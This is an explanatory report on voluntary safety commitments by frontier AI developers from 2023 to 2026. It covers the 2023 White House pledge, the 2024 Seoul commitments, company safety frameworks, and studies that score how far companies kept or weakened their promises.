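# Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

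## What the companies promised, and how to tell a strong promise from a weak one

Frontier developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Since July 2023 they have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law required. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them can run it) and let outsiders look at some of their work. In some cases, they have also promised to stop building a model they cannot make safe.

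Companies had several reasons to make these promises. One was that governments asked them to. The signatories of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, so the commitments stood in for a missing law. Congress was still at an impasse when six companies signed a second White House document in September 2026, which Duball called a stopgap in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies also wanted a planning tool. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have safeguards ready in time, a remark that Holden Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Finally, a company that regulates itself may hope to avoid outside regulation. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025)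 raise this possibility about the industry's promises generally in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

Some of the promises are joint, meaning that several companies sign one text with a government as host. Fifteen companies signed at the White House in 2023. Seven signed in July, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), and eight more in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Sixteen signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) that six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026.

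Companies also make promises individually in safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework.

A joint text is usually short and general, since rivals and officials have to agree on it, and no signatory can rewrite it alone. A company's own framework can be far more detailed, but the company can change it at any time, sometimes without making the change visible. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of twelve companies' frameworks and found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file with one containing different text while keeping the old web address or version label. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, also compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements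 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve companies mention updating their framework, nine set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and eight name conditions under which they would halt development.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies sign the White House commitments |
| 12 September 2023 | The White House announces eight more signatories |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its RSP |
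| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Seoul deadline for publishing a framework |
| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 of its framework |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law on frontier AI frameworks (SB 53) takes effect |
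| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes version 3 of its RSP |
| August 2026 | US government and developers settle a voluntary model-review framework |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 December 2026 | The White House publishes the accord's first deadlines |

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of the frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises that if a model reaches capability X, safeguard Y will already be in place. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, works through an example about weapons.

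1. The company names a threat. Here an AI model stands in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could build one.
2. It picks a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. In the example, the model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests a chance above 10 percent, for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.
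3. It evaluates its models against the threshold. Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers mostly set easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy task is probably a long way from the threshold. A pass is harder to interpret.
4. It states in advance which safeguards the threshold calls for. There are two in the example: a determined user must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights.
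5. Someone in the company decides whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.
6. If the safeguards are not ready, the company does not deploy the model, or even store it, until they are.

The last step, the pause commitment, matters most because without it the first five only describe a testing programme. Karnofsky notes that keeping it probably means halting development at the first warning signs, because a company that waits until a model has clearly crossed the line already has the dangerous weights on its servers.

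Part of the method's appeal is that people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. If dangerous models arrive next year, safeguards are due next year, but a signatory who expects them never to arrive has agreed to little more than some tests. The main weakness is in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that looks harmless in testing may show more dangerous abilities with other prompts or more tools, so evaluators can never fully rule it out, and somebody has to make a judgement call when a product launch depends on the answer. The method also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

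A competitor clause makes a company's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Karnofsky calls it an "escape clause" and recommends it for early voluntary promises. It lets a company stop complying if someone who ignores the rules is close to building a more capable model. There is a serious argument for this, because if a careful company stops while a careless one carries on, the dangerous model still gets built, and by the careless company. But the clause is also very convenient for a company that wants an exemption, since in a close race some rival is nearly always catching up, and the company itself judges that rival's safeguards from outside. If every developer has such a clause, each can cite the others, and all of them may end up only as careful as the least careful company.

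So it matters how broad the exception is. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes how Anthropic first reserved it for an "extreme emergency" and later extended it to any case where a rival was on course to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

### Six questions to ask of a promise

The strength of a promise depends partly on what it covers, because a company can more easily accept strict terms if they apply narrowly. The White House commitments of 2023 applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, which left out every model already on the market.

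A promise is stronger when outsiders can check whether its trigger has been met. A critic can measure whether a model "doubles the pace of AI research", but a trigger such as "substantially speeds up AI research" leaves the company to decide. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed this kind of number when they revised their triggers.

*What does it require?* Zhu ranks verbs by how strongly they commit a company. The strongest are "must", "will" and flat statements of practice ("we test every model"), followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". A single list can mix strong and weak commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, under the deadlines of December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but need only "aim to" convene an independent board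 committee by the end of January.

*What exceptions does it have?* The competitor clause is one exception, and an executive override is another. Coggins and colleagues point out that OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the company's safety group.

One test of a promise's strength is who checks that it is kept. This may be the company itself, its board, an auditor it pays or a public body. Outsiders can check very little unless the text is public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government kept its August 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models private, so the public cannot hold anyone to it.

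For most voluntary commitments, the penalty for a breach is bad press. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

Two invented pledges show how the questions work. Here is a short one:

> Before we release any model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can guide people with no training in biology through a harmless task that stands in for making a dangerous pathogen. If more than one in twenty succeed, we will not release the model until the same laboratory has tried to get past our safeguards and failed. We will publish the laboratory's report on the day of release. If we break this promise, we will pay $500 million into a health fund that we do not control.

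And a longer one:

> We take severe risks seriously. Our Safety Council aims to evaluate our most advanced models in nine areas, from biology and cyberattack to persuasion and loss of control, using methods such as automated benchmarks, expert attacks on our safeguards and studies with human participants. If the Council judges that a model may add substantially to a risk, it will recommend proportionate safeguards, such as filters, access controls, account monitoring and security for model weights. Our leadership will consider these recommendations and may approve release if it finds that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, or if comparable models are already available from other developers. We may invite external reviewers where appropriate, and we expect to share a summary of our findings. We will update this policy as the science matures.

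| Question | Short pledge | Long pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every released model, one threat | "Most advanced" models, nine areas |
| Trigger | More than one in twenty testers succeed | The Council's judgement |
| Requirement | "Will not release" | "Will recommend", "will consider" |
| Exceptions | None | Benefits, or rivals' models |
| Checker | Outside laboratory | The company, and outsiders "where appropriate" |
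| Breach | $500 million | Nothing stated |

The long pledge binds the company to very little, though its writers may have thought hard about risk. The company could skip the tests, which it only aimed to run; overrule the Council after considering its advice; release a model that coaches weapon-makers, if it found that the benefits outweighed the risk; and publish nothing, since it only expected to publish. None of this would breach the pledge. Counting firm verbs is not enough to identify a strong promise, because the pledge uses "will" three times, each time for an act that requires almost nothing of the company.

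The long pledge does cover more risks. A model could be very good at breaking into power grids and still pass the short one, so the short pledge is no use to a reader who mainly fears cyberattack.

### Ratchet and drift

Companies revise these documents and sign new ones, so their promises can also become stronger or weaker over time. The change is a ratchet if each round keeps the earlier promises and adds to them, and drift if revisions replace firm duties with goals, exceptions or the company's own judgement. Defined this loosely, almost any revision could count as either, because most add something and soften something.

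A ratchet can be told from drift by following each old promise into the new text and asking the six questions about it again. If there is a ratchet, every old promise should still be there and be at least as strong as before, so a dropped promise counts against a ratchet however many new ones are added. If there is drift, the firm promises in particular should weaken, as when "will" becomes "aim to", an adjective replaces a number, or an exception is added. A revision that loosens some promises and tightens others about equally is neither. A promise that has moved to another document has not been dropped if it is just as binding there.

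Zhu did much of this tracing by comparing twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 (75 percent) weakened the promise, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This is strong evidence against the view that the promises within the frameworks only get stronger over time.

Zhu's count is weaker evidence for drift. The same revisions added 173 new promises, a third of them in a single Meta revision. If these are counted with the strengthened promises, the totals are nearly level, with 249 weakened and 230 strengthened or new. Zhu also scored promises that were strengthened in some ways and weakened in others as weakened, and leaving those out lowers the weakened share to 70 percent. Losing a detail about monitoring counts the same as losing a commitment to pause. A Claude model did the first pass of the coding, and no human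 coder worked independently of Zhu, though two other Claude models found a similar lean towards weakening in a sample. The individual promises therefore still need to be read.

### Text, conduct and enforcement

The texts alone do not show what the companies did. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that some revisions introduced discretionary wording, but they caution that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public document, or the reverse. Anthropic's public document and its practice diverged in February 2026, when, Williams and Freund report, the company dropped its pause commitment in a revision but left its existing safeguards in place.

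Firm wording can even make a company behave worse, because a company that must pause when it reaches a threshold has a reason to avoid finding out that it has reached one. This incentive is real, though it was self-serving for Anthropic to cite it as one of its reasons for the change.

Whether outsiders can enforce a promise is also separate from how strongly it is worded, though the two are easy to confuse. Coggins and colleagues grade what a framework "demands", "requests", "encourages" or "allows", and conclude that OpenAI's version 2 demands no evaluation of any risk. The text supports this conclusion well, mainly because it leaves discretion to the chief executive. But they use "demands" only for requirements that nobody can work around, and they argue partly from the fact that the framework is only a PDF file. By that standard no voluntary document could demand anything, so neither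 the short pledge above nor the long one would qualify.

Enforcement does not make up for weak wording, either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but that duty would require almost nothing of a developer whose framework contained only the long pledge. The law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer the long pledge to the short one.

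## The 2023 White House commitments and how far they were kept

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to press them on the risks of their products. On 21 July seven companies (those four plus Amazon, Inflection and Meta) agreed to eight voluntary commitments. According to the official fact sheet, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces, the administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments and was already working on an executive order.

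Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. Many of the sixteen were not frontier developers. Salesforce, for example, mainly sells business software, but it signed essentially the same text as OpenAI.

### The eight commitments

The July version is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Its verbs vary a good deal in strength.

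1. The companies "commit to" internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous abilities and weak points. They "will ensure" that the tests give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyberattack; the use of tools and physical systems; self-replication; and societal harms such as bias.
2. They "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The firmer part is a promise to "establish or join" a forum, which "can facilitate" the sharing.
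3. They "invest in" cybersecurity and in protection against insiders. They "will treat" unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, which includes restricting access to staff who need it and running a programme to detect insider threats.
4. They "incent" outsiders to find and report flaws. A company can do this with new bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding its AI systems to a bug bounty programme it already runs.
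5. They "develop and deploy" mechanisms, such as watermarks, that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images. The promise leaves out text, and it leaves out any system that the company introduced before its watermark was ready.
6. They "publicly report" what their models can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate. They "commit to publish" a report for each significant new release, and the report "should include" the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing.
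7. They "prioritize" research on societal risks, and "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children.
8. They "develop and deploy" frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and they support training for students and workers.

The third and sixth commitments are fairly concrete, but the seventh seems very hard to break, and the eighth largely commits companies to keep making products.

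None of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold a model back. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text never explains how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release. A company could discover that its model helps novices make a pathogen, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. They also noticed a gap around open models, whose weights anyone can download. The security commitment covers theft and leaks of unreleased weights, but a company that deliberately publishes its weights, as Meta did with some of its most advanced models, does not breach it.

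### Which models, and for how long

The July pledge covers only models beyond the "current industry frontier" (the examples included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2), but "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the pledge covers most of the important models of the following years. If the frontier moves as models improve, a company that always trails the leader slightly never has a model in scope, however dangerous its models become.

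The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so a company such as Cohere could no longer escape the pledge by being behind OpenAI. But the White House also qualified the duties. Companies now had to attend to the five risk areas only "where relevant" to the model, and the passages on red-teaming and information sharing mentioned companies' contractual obligations. A new sentence in the preamble recognised that different companies have different responsibilities. Within two months, the pledge had become broader for companies behind the frontier but less demanding in its duties, so it was not clearly stronger or weaker overall.

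The companies say only that they "intend" to keep the commitments until regulation replaces them. The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that part of its pledge lapsed when California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

### No one to check

The pledge sets no capability thresholds, which came later with the companies' own frameworks and the Seoul commitments of 2024. The duties to test and report apply to public releases, so they probably don't cover a powerful model that a company uses only internally. Each company also decides for itself whether a release is "major" or "significant".

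The exceptions are mild. Companies may withhold findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This is reasonable, though the companies make that judgement themselves. No clause lets a company relax its commitments in response to competitors, but companies have little need for one because the pledge never requires them to stop developing or releasing a model.

The biggest weakness is that the White House created no body to monitor the companies and did not require them to report on their compliance. *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, noted on the day they were announced that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The public documents produced under the sixth commitment describe models and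 do not show whether a company has, for example, an insider threat programme. There was no penalty for a breach, though the July fact sheet promised that the administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

### A first step, or existing practice written down?

Most early reactions treated the pledge as a beginning. The White House called it "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed but said it had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected binding rules to take time and wrote that the pledge provided "some measure of accountability" until then (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*,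 2023). James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media was less hopeful because he thought many technology companies had a record of breaking voluntary pledges.

Ee and O'Brien raised the possibility that the pledge might block regulation. A government that already has the companies' promises may feel less pressure to pass a law. Congress had still not passed one when the White House sought new promises in 2026, so the pledge has a poor record as a step towards federal legislation. That does not show that the pledge prevented legislation, because Congress might well have failed to act even without it.

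The other reading is that the companies had mostly written down what they were already doing, and the text gives this some support. Any developer has a commercial reason to protect unreleased weights, and a company with a bug bounty programme could keep the fourth commitment by expanding that programme. In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI promised to "continue to pilot and refine" its governance practices, which suggests that it did not expect to change course. KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the same day that his company would go further than the pledge, so Microsoft presumably did not find the pledge itself very demanding.

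One apparent counterexample is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched five days after the announcement. The second commitment had called for a forum of this kind, but the companies had probably planned it already, since five days is very little time to set one up.

### How the companies scored

The most thorough assessment of the companies' conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They scored all sixteen signatories.

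The pledge does not define what counts as keeping it, so the researchers first divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven per commitment, each based on a passage from the text. A company got one point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the passage described, and otherwise got nothing. Only Google and Inflection, for example, earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

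They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, such as model reports, blog posts and policies, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed. The two scorers agreed 75.6 percent of the time, which the researchers call substantial agreement. That is not especially high for yes-or-no questions, where two coin flips would match half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Such vagueness also makes it easy for a company to persuade itself that it has complied.

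The average score was 54 percent in the published version's abstract, 53.3 percent in its results section, and 52 percent in the August 2025 preprint. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of the 30 indicators). Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The preprint breaks the scores down by commitment. The published version changes a few of the underlying scores, but the pattern is similar.

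| Commitment | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Information sharing | 50% | 0 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |

Security of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17 percent. The published paper's results section also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which cannot be right because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average could be at most 20.8 percent. Only Anthropic indicated that it had an insider threat programme, which every signatory had promised for models in scope.

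The 92 percent score for watermarks is high partly because many of the fourteen companies that got full marks make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9 percent, which is still the best result for any commitment.

The red-teaming results may be the most informative about severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all five risk areas in the first commitment. They were also the only two companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

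### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the September signers averaged 44.6 percent. The July group had two more months to publish evidence, but both groups had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues suspect the pledge suited the first group's business better.

Inflection signed in July but scored only 36.7 percent, about the same as Adobe or Palantir. The other six July signatories, which averaged 74.4 percent, are the same six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. So the gap between early and late signatories is mostly a gap between six large developers and everyone else. A little of the gap comes from the scoring itself, because forum membership was the main way to earn the point for taking part in a body that shares information about risks.

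Several of the later signatories largely do not develop their own models, and the researchers think a commitment to guard model weights made little sense for such companies. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the later signatories cared less about their promises.

### What scoring by disclosure can show

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a company could score zero without having broken its word. Apart from the sixth commitment, the pledge did not require the companies to publish anything about their compliance. Adobe, for example, runs internal red-teaming on its image generator, Firefly, but got no point for it because the company had not made clear which risks the tests covered.

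This matters most for the security of model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but we still cannot tell whether the eleven companies that scored zero had poor security or simply did not disclose their security measures.

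Scores can also be too high. Since the researchers used only the companies' own statements, a company that exaggerated could earn a point it did not deserve. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

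The researchers did reject some claims. Meta argued that publishing information about its models fulfilled the promise to share information, but the researchers gave no credit for material that was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it did not get the point.

The average of about half is therefore better read as the share of the pledge that an outsider could confirm from company documents about a year and a half after the first signatures. The companies may have kept more or less than that. Still, so low a share is a poor result for a pledge meant to earn the public's trust, even if every company was secretly doing everything it had promised.

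The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because there are no scores from before July 2023 to compare with. For instance, every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies like to advertise their models' abilities and would surely have done so without a pledge.

An earlier check reached similar results by a different method. In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders and public reporting. Both checks relied heavily on what the companies chose to disclose.

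Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as compliance, fit each company's role and let the public verify them. They suggest, for example, that each signatory publish a report within six months on what it has done about each promise. Fitting commitments to each company need not be very difficult. In September 2024 the same administration obtained separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms.

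### After the change of administration

President Trump took office in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. He did not cancel the 2023 pledge, which was a set of promises by companies and did not depend on the order. But the administration that had promised to remind the companies of their responsibilities had left office. Its announcement of the September signatories remains available on an archived website.

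The pledge's status had become uncertain, as Anthropic's handling of it shows. In November 2024 Anthropic publicly listed it among eight sets of voluntary commitments. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, reported that the company had removed the pledge from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company still intended to honour it, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By August 2025 the pledge was fourth on Anthropic's published list, as it had been before.

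The removal was a bad sign for transparency, but given Clark's statement and the later list, it is weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned the promises. It is more revealing that Anthropic made little use of the pledge while it was listed. On the November 2024 page, the company matched its practices to related commitments, such as the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, but never to the 2023 White House pledge. It did not do so in the July 2026 update either.

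In September 2026, the White House obtained a new accord signed by the leaders of six companies. Going by the names in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), all of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledge.

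## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the February 2025 deadline

On 21 May 2024, ten months after the first companies signed the White House pledge, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the UK and South Korea. Nine of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also signed that pledge. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu from China.

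Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments just before the deadline for their main promise, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that the four were the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

The Seoul summit followed the first in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where four leading developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the institute this access by late April 2024. The Seoul text was easier to check because its main promise had a deadline.

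### The promise to publish a framework

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and the Seoul commitments drew on them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation. These three mostly had to continue what they were already doing, while companies such as Meta and Amazon had to write a framework.

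AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which sets three outcomes and groups eight numbered paragraphs under them. Most of the substance is under the first outcome, effective management of risk.

Under the commitments, companies will assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it, and monitor how close their models are to reaching them. A company can define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk or another measure, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. Companies should also explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations and take advice from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as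 appropriate". They will describe the safeguards meant to keep risks below the thresholds.

Paragraph IV has the strongest wording. Each company agrees to set out what it intends to do if a model's risks reach a threshold, including how it will ensure that it proceeds only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level. This commitment to pause has no exception for cases where a competitor goes ahead.

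The commitment not to proceed is still weaker than it looks. Each company chooses its own threshold and judges its own remaining risk, so a careless company could set the threshold very high and never have to stop. The preamble also states that the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve, and that a company will publicly explain any change. Read literally, this means only the three broad outcomes are fixed, and a signatory can revise even its refusal to proceed if it gives its reasons. The drafters probably had improvements in mind, since the sentence begins with the evolving state of the science, but it doesn't rule out changes for the worse.

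The promise to explain changes has some value. The nine unannounced replacements that Zhu found seem inconsistent with it, at least where the new file changed a signatory's approach.

The second outcome is internal accountability. Companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work. The third is transparency. Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share some of what they withhold with trusted actors such as governments. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess their models and their compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

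### Compared with the White House pledge

The signatories also affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight commitments of the White House pledge in the same order but in less detail. The list replaces the pledge's five areas for red-teaming with "severe and novel threats", and its promise of a report on each significant release with a general promise to report publicly. The nine companies that had signed both texts were still committed to the more detailed version, while the other signatories committed only to the shorter one.

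| Question | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models beyond the industry frontier | Models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Trigger | None | Thresholds that each company sets |
| Requirement | Test, report, protect weights | The same in outline, plus a framework by February 2025 and a refusal to proceed above a threshold |
| Exceptions | Dangerous findings may stay private | Some commercial information may too, and approaches "may evolve" |
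| Checker | None | None |
| Breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The new definition covers models that merely equal the best, but a company that trails the leaders can still argue that it has no frontier model. The September 2023 version of the White House pledge had closed this gap, and the Seoul text reopened it. Samsung, for example, could argue that it owed no framework because it trained no frontier model, though it is then hard to see why it signed.

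The Seoul text did broaden coverage in another way, by applying to development as well as public releases. But it never mentions a company's internal use of its own models. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, regretted this omission in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024). He thought much of the risk might come from companies using AI systems internally to do AI development.

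The Seoul text is clearly stronger than the White House pledge on triggers and requirements, because the pledge never obliged a company to hold a model back. Under the Seoul text, a company that had set a sensible threshold could not release a model it knew to be dangerous without breaking its commitment.

Again, the governments appointed nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for noncompliance. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but told reporters that regulation would have to accompany it. A spokesperson for the UK's technology department told Computer Weekly that the agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

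Governments could also have supplied common thresholds, but they did not, and each company wrote its own. Twenty-seven nations and the EU had agreed at the same summit to work together on identifying shared thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under the companies' commitments, thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, so these would have had some influence on the companies' own.

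### What the companies had published by the deadline

Two organisations tracked which companies had published safety policies, using different criteria. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists any published company policy for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. METR does not judge the quality of the policies and warns that listing one does not endorse its substance.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that noticed the White House pledge missing from Anthropic's website, used a stricter test in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The group checked whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It also gave each company a letter grade, based mainly on the quality of its commitments as written.

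In a press release nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) said that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every component of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks this result down into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

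METR's count appears more favourable. METR (2025) already listed twelve policies in March 2025, ten from original signatories and two from the late joiners Magic and Nvidia. The two results are compatible, because the six original signatories missing from METR's list (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are probably the six that fell short in the tracker. The sources differ on companies that published inadequate policies. Meta and xAI are on METR's list, but the Midas Project named both among the companies that had failed to fulfil every component.

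xAI shows how much depends on the test. Its February 2025 document was a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project. The company published a fuller version in August, six months late. METR had counted the draft, labelled as such, in March. A reader who wants to know whether xAI met the deadline should probably trust the stricter test here, since a framework full of placeholders does not set out how a company will manage anything.

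The deadline seems to have led companies to publish frameworks. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR listed the same twelve companies in March and December, so most of the 2025 announcements must have come in the first three months of the year. A copy of METR's list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February. The dates fit the summit much better than they fit European rules, though companies may also have been preparing for those rules. This is stronger evidence of an effect than any available for the White House pledge.

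The Paris summit put little pressure on the companies that had not published a framework. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, notes that speakers emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a turn to "boosterism". The summit was an especially good occasion for a government to ask Mistral for its framework, because the company is French and France's president was the host.

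### The count since then

The count stopped rising after March 2025. METR still listed twelve companies in December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise found that eight of the twenty signatories had not kept their promise to publish.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Framework on METR's list by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
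| Draft by March 2025, fuller version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Partial document only, as of December 2025 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing, as of December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Nothing, as of June 2026 | Mistral, Zhipu |

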